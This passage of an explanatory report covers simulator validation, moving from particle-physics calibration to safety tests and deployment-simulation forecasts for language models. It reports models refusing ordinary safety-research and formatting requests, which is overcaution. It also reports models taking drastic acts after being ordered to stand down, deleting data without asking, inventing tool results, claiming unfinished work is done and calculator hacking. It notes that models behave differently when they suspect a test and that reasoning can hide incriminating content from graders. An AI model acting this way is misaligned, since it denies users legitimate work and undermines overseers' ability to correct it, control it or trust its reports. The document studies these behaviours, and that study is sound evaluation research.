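The corrections also go out of date. *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in the CMS high-level trigger* (2026) notes that CMS trained some classifiers on simulations of a detector in ideal condition, while radiation and hardware failures degrade the real one. The CMS team therefore checked the classifiers against collisions from 2024. Some corrections are very uncertain even where data exist. *Performance and efficiency of a transformer-based quark/gluon jet tagger* (2025) reports uncertainties above 100% in some ranges for a classifier that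 separates quark jets from gluon jets.

In *ATLAS b-jet identification performance and efficiency measurement with tt̄ events* (2019), the control sample had few b-jets with momentum above 400 GeV. For that range, the physicists kept the last measured ratio and added uncertainty to it. They estimated the added uncertainty by changing the parts of the simulation known to affect the classifier, one at a time, and recalculating the efficiency. The uncertainty from modelling the jets was 2% at 400 GeV and about 4% at 1,000 GeV.

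One of these changes added collisions between the b-particles themselves and the detector material, which the standard simulation ignored. The effect reached about 2% at 1,000 GeV.

Extra uncertainty of this kind is still normal. *Search for single production of vector-like quarks decaying into W(ℓν)b* (2025) had measured corrections for b-jets only up to 300 GeV, and added an uncertainty for jets above that. *Search for pair-produced vector-like T-quarks decaying into Ht final states* (2026) did the same for jets outside the range of its calibration data.

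### Conditions with no real trials

The navy's dummies would serve as its control sample, but it would have dozens of them, while ATLAS has many thousands of events. The navy would also have to decide what to do about places where it can't lay dummies.

Suppose all 60 dummies lay on sand, where the simulated rate was 0.77 and the real rate was 0.62, and the simulated rate on mud is 0.40. Subtracting the 15-point gap on sand gives a real rate of 0.25 on mud. Multiplying by the ratio of the real rate to the simulated rate on sand, as the physicists do, gives 0.32. If the simulator's error comes from something that occurs only on sand, the real rate on mud is 0.40. The trials on sand fit all three answers equally well, so more of them would not help choose between the answers.

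The confidence interval would not reveal this. Say the true detection rate is 65% on sand and 35% on mud, and half the mines in the bay lie on mud. The real rate for the bay is then 50%, but dummies laid only on sand would give an estimate near 65%, and the interval around it would keep shrinking as the navy added more dummies. Luo and colleagues state that, for *X4Val*, data from elsewhere can improve the predictions, but the trials in the final estimate must come from the conditions in which the system will operate. Prediction-powered inference, control variates and the betting method share this requirement.

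The physicists' approach to high-momentum jets is the best available substitute, but it offers no such guarantee. It rests on judgement, as any extrapolation does under the engineering standards. It works reasonably well for them because they know which effects grow with momentum and can vary each one in the simulation. The navy could likewise vary how deep a mine sinks into mud, if its simulator models sound in sediment. The error bar would still leave out any effect that nobody has thought of or that the simulator can't represent.

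Even if the navy places the dummies at random throughout the bay, the guarantee covers only the average detection rate. The interval for the bay can be correct even if the classifier misses every mine in some rare condition. To learn the detection rate in each condition, the navy has to lay dummies in each one, and dividing 60 dummies evenly among six kinds of seabed leaves ten for each.

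## Simulated scenarios for testing the safety of language models

Language models are networks trained to predict text, and people now use them as agents that run commands, edit files and deal with customers. Before releasing one, a developer may want to know whether it would sabotage its users' research or follow an instruction that injures someone. Waiting for a real case is unacceptable, so researchers invent situations in which the model could do harm and record what it does. Developers often can't check these simulations with a real-world test, as a navy can by laying dummy mines when it doubts its sonar simulator.

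### Building a scenario

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe scenarios they built at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They used Petri, an open-source tool that runs scenarios mostly with other language models. A researcher first describes the situation and the behaviour of interest. One model, the evaluator, then plays every part except that of the target, the model being tested. It writes the target's starting instructions, defines its tools and sends it messages as the user. When the target opens a file, the evaluator makes up the contents. A third model, the grader, then scores the transcript. Bloom, another tool from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also automates the writing of the scenarios.

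In the institute's scenarios, the target is a research assistant inside an AI company. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the research would alter the target or a different model, and whether the target was helping a user or working alone. For example, the target might have to write training data that would make it slower to report suspected wrongdoing to the authorities. If it objected to the change, it could sabotage the work by writing poor data.

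The evaluator can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach, often after the target refuses or mentions being tested. Rewinding helps find rare behaviour but makes it hard to say how often that behaviour occurs. If a target has a 10% chance of misbehaving in each attempt, it has a 57% chance of doing so at least once in eight attempts. Souly and colleagues therefore report separate results for the last attempt, any attempt and the average over all attempts.

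The grader makes mistakes too. It flagged a small share of the transcripts as sabotage, but every one in the sample the researchers read was a false alarm. Reading flagged transcripts can't reveal sabotage that the grader missed.

### What replaces the physics

| Part of the test | Sonar simulator | Safety scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Seafloor, target shape and vehicle path | Role, task, files and tools |
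| Source of the system's inputs | Equations for how sound travels and scatters | A language model playing the user and the tools |
| Correct label | Known, because the user placed the mine | A judgement by a grader or a person |
| Effect of the system's answer | None on the image | Changes everything that follows |

Physics simulators and simulated scenarios for language models both let researchers change one setting and hold the rest fixed. Engineers can check a propagation model against exact solutions, but no tested equation predicts what an impatient customer or a research manager will write next, so evaluators can only check simulated people against real ones. Engineers can also often judge whether a new site introduces new physics, but nobody has a similar rule for judging whether a simulation that matches a shop's customers will also match a laboratory's staff.

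A sonar classifier may exploit a simulator's flaws, but it has no concept of a test. A language model can also infer from such flaws that its situation is artificial and act differently as a result. Its recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. A language model can therefore be both the system under test and the discriminator that tries to tell simulated scenarios from real ones.

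### Simulated users compared with people

Two 2026 studies measured how well language models imitate users. Both used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from shop or airline customers. A language model normally plays the customer, and the agent succeeds if it leaves the company's database in the correct state. The benchmark measures competence rather than safety, but safety scenarios rely on the same kind of simulated user.

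*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users as customers in the same 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2 in every case, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose models playing customers made the agent's job too easy. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers also tended to supply details early. In an example from *UserProxyBench* (2026), a simulated customer states its phone number before the agent asks. This removes a step the task was meant to test but doesn't affect the agent's score.

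Zhou and colleagues tried to correct these habits by instructing GPT-5-mini to behave more like the participants. Some features of its messages became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and its predictions of the agent's success got worse. SIMPLER's developers saw a similar result when they corrected the background of a robot scene but not the arm.

Participants' judgments of success also differed from the benchmark's scores. They considered 70.6% of the cases the benchmark scored as failures to be successful, and a third of the cases it scored as successes to be failures or only partly successful. Some of these differences may be participants' mistakes, since a customer can't see the database.

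Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used GPT-4o as the agent and ran each of the shop tasks five times with a simulated user. They then chose three tasks at each possible success rate from 0% to 100%, 18 in total, so the simulated average was about 50% by design. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The average gap within each level of difficulty was 15.1 percentage points, but the overall gap was smaller because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated user, and with 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

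Luck probably explains part of the gap on the hardest tasks. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will fail five attempts in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks in that group were easier than they looked. This kind of luck would not bring the 60% group down to 39%.

The result also depends on which model plays the customer and which people the simulation is supposed to represent. Across all 115 shop tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% when only the simulated user changed. Among the American participants, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulation and reality was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A simulated user checked against one group may therefore not accurately predict how well an agent will serve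 another.

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. If each of those tasks also has a simulated run, the human and simulated runs form the paired trials that prediction-powered inference requires.

### Cues from the task and from the environment

A target model might suspect a test because the task is unusual, or because the user and the files seem fake. To separate these causes, Souly and colleagues collected real sessions in which the institute's staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model summarized the task in each session, and the researchers ran the same tasks in simulation, using an improved version of Petri that copied Claude Code's instructions and tools. Because the tasks were the same, any difference between the real and simulated versions should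 come mainly from the environment.

They showed models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was more likely to be an evaluation. When the tasks were the same, most models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. When the simulated transcripts came from the sabotage scenarios, the models identified them much more accurately, often citing the high stakes. The new environment was therefore fairly convincing to these models, but the tasks revealed that it was a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly found that, in open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), awareness depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario was.

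The researchers also counted how often a target mentioned, without being asked, that it might be in a test. The Opus 4.5 preview did so in 12.7% of cases when it answered directly and 17.1% when it reasoned first. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers could not read its reasoning.

Souly and colleagues point out that a test can still represent a model's behaviour when the task itself makes the model suspicious, because the model will probably be just as suspicious if it later meets the same task in real use. This argument applies only to tasks that occur in real use. The real sessions were ordinary coding work, so we can't tell from them how a model would react to a genuine request to help change its own values.

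### Making scenarios more realistic

In September 2026, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues tested two improvements to Petri in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. In critique refinement, the evaluator drafts its next message or tool result, and a separate copy of the target explains what makes the draft look like a test. The evaluator then revises the draft, and a copy of the target chooses the more realistic version. In the main experiments, four drafts went through this process in parallel, twice each, and then competed in a knockout contest. The other method, DISH, runs the target inside real coding software, such as Claude Code, while the evaluator controls what the target sees.

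The researchers measured the realism win rate, which is how often the target model ranks a test transcript as more realistic than one from real use. A rate of 50% would mean the model can't tell them apart. Critique refinement used 149 scenarios, while DISH used 12 coding scenarios and a reworded version of each.

| Target | All scenarios: ordinary Petri | All scenarios: critique refinement | Coding: ordinary Petri | Coding: DISH |
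|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not in this test | Not in this test | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Combining the methods gave the highest win rate for every target in the coding scenarios, but that rate was only 9% for GPT-5.5. With DISH alone, only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant.

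A win rate of 26% means that the target picks out the test in 74% of pairs, much like a discriminator with an AUC of 0.74. For sonar images, an AUC of p allowed detection rates to differ by up to 2p − 1. By the same reasoning, Sonnet 4.6's rate of harmful behaviour could differ by up to 48 percentage points between these tests and real use, and Opus 4.8's by up to 86. The true differences may be far smaller than these limits if the models ignore what they can detect, or larger if they use cues they missed when ranking the transcripts.

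These win rates reflect cues from both the task and the environment. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore re-created 50 real Claude Code sessions, starting from the user's first message. Even with the same task, neither method alone raised the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. The older models in the institute's study did little better than guessing in a similar comparison. The two teams asked different questions about different transcripts, but newer models seem to detect flaws in the environment that older ones missed. Researchers may therefore have to recheck a simulated environment for each new model.

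Copies of the target both choose the drafts and score the result, so some of the gain from critique refinement may come from fitting the scenario to its judge. Other models that read the transcripts found fewer remarks about being tested, which is some separate evidence of improvement.

The method also changed what the tests covered. The GPT-5.5 tests followed their original descriptions less closely, averaging 0.73 out of 1, down from 0.88. GPT-5.5's score for worrying behaviour fell, while the other three models' scores rose. In the ordinary tests, much of GPT-5.5's score came from drastic acts, such as emailing a regulator, after it had found evidence of wrongdoing, been bluntly ordered to stand down and had no person it could reach. The refined tests never combined these three conditions. They more often involved harm hidden in routine work, which Sonnet 4.6 went along with. Each score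 could be right for its own mix of cases, so a developer would still have to find out which mix is closer to real use.

Making a scenario more realistic doesn't always change how models behave. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the evaluator real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The average win rate for realism rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the models being tested exploited loopholes in their coding tasks about as often as before. Other researchers avoid inventing most of the scenario. OpenAI, for example, replays recorded conversations.

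### Does suspicion change behaviour?

A safety test that the model recognizes as a test is invalid only if the model acts on that recognition, though people commonly argue that recognition alone is enough. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognizing a test, saying so and acting on it.

Evidence that models recognize tests is the easiest to find. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B. It distinguished test prompts from real ones with an AUC of 0.82. In each of four sets of deception tests, it labelled between 37% and 100% of the prompts as test-like. The network evidently contained information about whether a prompt was a test, but the model may not have used it.

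In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open-weight models to classify transcripts as tests or real use. The best model had an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Some models were only recognizing a typical test format. When the researchers varied the format independently of the purpose, one model's AUC fell from 0.676 to 0.508. A model's skill at detecting tests also poorly predicted most other measures of awareness, and only one of fifteen correlations was statistically significant.

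The same team sent harmful requests to 35 models with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Because the models complied slightly less often when told the situation was real than when told about a grader, these averages don't support Nayan and colleagues' argument that test results overstate how safely a model will behave in use. However, a statement in a prompt may affect a model differently from the model's own inference that it is being tested.

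*SayDo* (Alt, November 2026) is a benchmark of eleven laboratory and household tasks in which something in the scene makes an ordinary instruction dangerous. For example, an operator asks for two bottles to be combined when, according to the records, one holds bleach and the other hydrochloric acid. Each task appears in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm. In four settings the model gives a single answer, while in the two closed-loop settings it issues one command at a time and sees the result. Alt also recorded models' unprompted suspicion that they were being tested. This suspicion was common when the hazard came immediately, so Alt put one or two harmless tasks before it.

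Among hazardous episodes with visible reasoning, the models suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of closed-loop episodes. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of episodes when it suspected a test and 39% when it didn't. The two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test.

The difference may have little to do with suspicion. Across all six models, suspicion was more common in the single-turn settings, where unsafe actions were rarer (21% of episodes, compared with 43% in the closed loop). A hypothetical model might act unsafely in 20% of 440 single-turn episodes and 70% of 220 closed-loop episodes, whether or not it suspects a test. If it suspected one at the rates above, it would act unsafely in 27% of the episodes with suspicion and 38% of those without, an 11-point gap that suspicion did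 not cause. DeepSeek's gap was 15 points, so most of it could have arisen this way if its figures combine all the settings. An obvious hazard could also produce a gap by making a model more likely both to suspect a test and to decline.

Experiments that change a model's suspicion that it is being tested give better evidence of how that suspicion affects behaviour, but their results are mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarizes several. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted text into the reasoning of open-weight models and found that stated awareness had little effect on their behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often on a safety benchmark. *The prompt is the tell not the reasoning trace*, by an independent researcher, describes an apparent effect of 22 percentage points that disappeared when the experiment was repeated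 on new prompts.

Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity directly, a technique called steering. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* applied steering to several open-weight models and found that awareness of being tested can lead a model to aim for a good result, or to comply more readily with harmful requests because the stakes seem unreal. Ignoring this awareness could therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced the model's remarks about testing and increased its misbehaviour. Those features might also help a model notice fraudulent requests, so lost test awareness may not be the only cause of the increase.

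### Suspicion that a model doesn't mention

Counting a model's remarks about being tested misses any suspicion of a test that doesn't appear in its text. In the safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers found such cases with a method that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. They reported them in Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes research on the internal workings of its models.

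Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tested whether removing a model's remarks about being tested also removes the change in its behaviour. They trained models to add type hints (optional notes in Python code) more often in tests than in real use, then regenerated the models' reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. One model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests, and another 65.3 points more often. Because the behaviour was deliberately trained, these figures don't indicate how common it is, but they do show that a model can behave differently in tests without mentioning them.

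In *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, Aranguri proposes using a model's next-word probabilities to estimate how likely it is to say that it suspects a test, even when it does not. This should catch cases where the model nearly voiced suspicion, but it may not help with a model that has learned never to mention tests.

### Conclusions that survive awareness

The weakest of the four claims about a simulated test is that it exposes a failure, and this claim needs the least realism. In SayDo's simulator, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash poured bleach into hydrochloric acid after noting that this would release chlorine gas, so we can't assume that the model will always refuse when it recognizes the danger. However, its reasoning also described the environment as a "simulated eval" and the test as one that "probably wants the pour done", so it might have acted differently in a real laboratory.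 A developer could check this by repeating the test on a real bench with harmless liquids in the labelled bottles.

Comparing versions of the same scenario can also be informative. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Kimi K2.5 reported wrongdoing in 65% of runs when a file it read described surveillance. When the researchers replaced that description with mundane material, the rate fell to zero. General suspicion of the scenario probably doesn't explain the drop, because nearly everything else stayed the same, but the surveillance material could itself have made the scenario look like a test.

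If suspicion is more common on one side of a comparison than the other, researchers can estimate how much of the result this could explain. In SayDo, suspicion was 13 percentage points less common in the closed-loop settings than in the single-turn ones, and unsafe actions were 22 points more common. If the models voiced all their suspicions, the difference in suspicion could explain at most 13 of those 22 points, even if suspicion always prevented an unsafe action.

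Some behaviour seen in simulated scenarios also occurs in real work. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused to help with the institute's simulated safety research. Sonnet 4.5 also refused two real requests from the researchers while they were preparing the study, one of which was only for help formatting the scenario descriptions. Two incidents are too few to confirm the refusal rate in the simulations.

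The institute's main result, that none of the four models committed sabotage, is harder to interpret. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that it won't be caught. If every scenario contains a cue that lowers that confidence, running more scenarios won't reveal the behaviour.

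## Safety forecasts checked against deployed models

A developer can forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release by replaying conversations that people had with an earlier model. In this method, called deployment simulation, the new model writes its own reply to each recorded conversation, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. The navy's equivalent would be to run a new classifier on images that a vehicle recorded while using the old one. Real people wrote the requests, so the developer doesn't have to simulate them, and the forecast can be checked once the model is in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports such checks at OpenAI on the GPT-5 series, which is used in ChatGPT.

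### From recorded conversations to a checked forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment that imitates the real service.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers aren't yet tracking.
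4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and write fixed instructions for a grader model. The share of replies that the grader flags for each kind is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders score real conversations with the new model.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

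Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026: about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold for those uses.

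The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern unsafe content, such as hateful material or help with violent crime. The other nine include inventing the output of a tool, claiming that unfinished work is done, and stating in the reasoning that the conversation is an evaluation.

### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 20 forecasts for each of three releases, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Across the 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where an error by a factor of two counts the same for a rare behaviour as for a common one. The median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

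The correlation makes the forecasts look better than they are, because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation between forecast and actual rates is about 0.88. Assuming that every rate is unchanged from GPT-5.2 gives 0.87, and the median error is about 1.5 for both methods. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
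|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The rate was forecast to fall to a sixth of GPT-5.2's, but it tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

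To compare the methods, the team used a scoring rule it had chosen in advance. If a behaviour occurs at rate f and the forecast was p, then

loss = −[f ln p + (1 − f) ln(1 − p)]

The loss is lowest when p equals f. Deployment simulation had a lower loss than assuming no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The study therefore found no evidence that simulation is better overall (p-value 0.66). Large errors on common behaviours contribute most to this average. Simulation reduced the loss most on tool results, where it predicted the threefold rise, and increased it by about as much on invented facts. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

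A developer cannot predict which behaviours will become more common by assuming no change. For that question, Williams and colleagues compared simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test set of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. The set covers nine of the unsafe-content categories. For changes by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Across all 27 changes, simulation was right in 20 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

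Three of the challenging prompts' six failures concern extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. Simulation got all three right, but each time the two simulated rates differed by only about one reply in 200,000. Without extremism, simulation correctly predicts 9 of 10 large changes and the challenging prompts 7, a much smaller advantage.

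Simulation also predicted the size of large changes fairly well. For GPT-5.4, it predicted the new rate more accurately than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the other 9. But a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change, and selecting categories with large changes guarantees that the old rate will predict them poorly.

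### Which forecasts came before the release

The team publicly registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the actual rates. The team therefore did not know the outcomes when it made the April forecasts, but OpenAI could not have used those forecasts when it decided to release the model.

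The March forecasts were not significantly better than either alternative (p = 0.64 against the old rates and 0.13 against estimates from the challenging prompts). In April, the comparison with the challenging prompts initially gave p = 0.006. Williams and colleagues then corrected two mistakes in their inputs, both of which had favoured simulation. One was a GPT-5.2 rate for invented facts entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The corrected p-value is 0.047, which they say should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

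### Splitting the error by source

A forecast can go wrong because people hold different conversations with the new model, or because the simulated environment differs from the real service. The researchers separated these errors with an extra simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to recorded conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. Call its rate s, the original forecast p and the actual rate f. Then

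p/f = (p/s) × (s/f)

Both p and s are based on replies that the same model wrote in the same simulated environment, so p/s measures only the effect of the change in conversations. Both s and f use conversations from the same deployment, so s/f measures the effect of the environment. The errors from these two effects can partly cancel.

With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The change in conversations can therefore explain a factor of at most about 2.5 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, and the environment must account for at least a factor of eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software generating the replies differed from the software in the real service, which they have since fixed. Calculator hacking probably had the largest error because it depends on how the model uses a tool.

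A developer can measure the environment error before release by replaying the current model's conversations with that same model. If the error is about the same for the current and new models, it cancels when the developer compares their simulations. For example, the simulated rate of hate rose from 14.3 for GPT-5.2 to 25.1 for GPT-5.4, a factor of 1.76. Multiplying GPT-5.2's actual rate of 17.9 by this factor gives a forecast of 31, which is closer to the true 39.0 than the original 25.1. For harassment, the same correction raises the forecast from 36.5 to 54, against a true rate of 63.4. For sexual content, however, it makes the forecast worse, lowering it from 92 to 81 when the true rate was 110. Like the physicists' ratios for b-jets, the correction assumes that an error measured in one situation also applies in another.

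Rates also change while a single model is deployed. In the median category, they varied more within a deployment than between successive deployments, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during deployments. Williams and colleagues used past conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have worked better.

### Replays that look like real use

Replayed conversations largely avoid the cues that reveal invented scenarios as tests. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as real use or evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each type of traditional test as evaluation, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. It mostly recognized the tests by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations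 it misclassified involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

Replays can produce similar percentages and still miss something that matters. In an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a reader asked what makes models mention evaluation in replayed conversations. The reply was that tool errors and other surprises often prompt it, which is probably why models mentioned evaluation slightly less often in simulation. Williams and colleagues note elsewhere that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. A simulation with too few tool failures could therefore look convincing and still forecast too little misbehaviour.

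### Simulating the tools

Tools are a bigger problem when the model is a coding agent, which may make hundreds of tool calls. Many of these calls depend on files or network services that have changed since the session was recorded. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 recorded coding sessions by OpenAI staff.

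To measure realism, the researchers ran a discriminator test in which a judge based on GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Together, these raised the figure to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, the simulated rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

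The original session helps most when the new model makes the same tool calls as the old one, because the simulator can copy the recorded responses. It helps less when the new model makes different calls, which is also when its behaviour is most likely to have changed.

A discriminator test can't show that simulated rates of rare behaviour match the real ones. By the limit that applied to sonar images, the rates could differ by one percentage point even if no judge could identify the real session more than 50.5% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 42% of the time, so the rates could differ by 16 points. The severe misbehaviour OpenAI wants to forecast occurs in around 0.1% of sessions, so only counts from real use can confirm such a forecast.

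### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't repeat the main study because OpenAI's recorded conversations are private. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free use of older models. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

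Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning either. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. With WildChat data, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared at close to its real rate, although the old conversations contained no examples of it. But errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to tool use as for the others. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, so the sample contained little of the long, tool-based work in which agents go wrong.

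Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of the models had published scores from Petri, the tool that runs invented scenarios, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Both rankings come from artificial tests, so their agreement doesn't show that either matches real use. Petri's scenarios are designed to test for serious misconduct, but Sheahan and Carroll suggest that its overall scores may largely reflect common faults such as false statements, which would also show up in the WildChat comparison.

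### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI now uses deployment simulation routinely, but it has not always been able to complete the fifth step. It made forecasts for GPT-5.5 by replaying GPT-5.4's conversations, then changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the actual rates, as it acknowledged in July 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomed the attention to ordinary use but complained that changes in method make many of OpenAI's measurements impossible to compare with earlier ones. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping the old simulator until after checking the forecast.

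OpenAI compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with one of GPT-5.5, which removes errors that affect both models equally. It forecast that the new model would produce 40% more forbidden sexual content and about 30% fewer false claims of completed work, along with two other significant changes. OpenAI used a significance threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories at once. At that threshold, testing 20 categories would flag about two by chance if nothing had changed.

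One of the GPT-5.6 Sol forecasts has some support from real use. Replayed coding sessions suggested the model would more often take actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When OpenAI monitored its staff's real sessions, it saw increases of similar size.

Simulated users gave a less reliable warning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on an August update, describes long conversations in which a language model plays a troubled user. In these simulations, the share of acceptable replies about self-harm fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, but experiments with real users showed no increase in bad replies. OpenAI plans to investigate. The results could both be correct, because the simulated conversations are deliberately difficult and conversations like these would make up only a small part of real use.

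In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 replayed coding tasks. Graders flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but Astra also mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an evaluation in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, so replaying real tasks had evidently not removed evaluation awareness. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned it, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. Stated suspicion therefore probably doesn't explain the difference, though Astra may have had suspicions it didn't state.

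The grader may also miss some misaligned actions because it relies on the model's reasoning to identify them. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information than that of earlier models, so some of the drop in flags could be due to the grader missing more. Rerunning the same grader after release wouldn't reveal this, because it would miss the same things in real sessions and the forecast would look accurate. Checking for it would take other evidence, such as users' complaints or a close examination of what the agent did to their files.

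### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations. The chance that a simulation of 1 million conversations includes at least one such failure is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095

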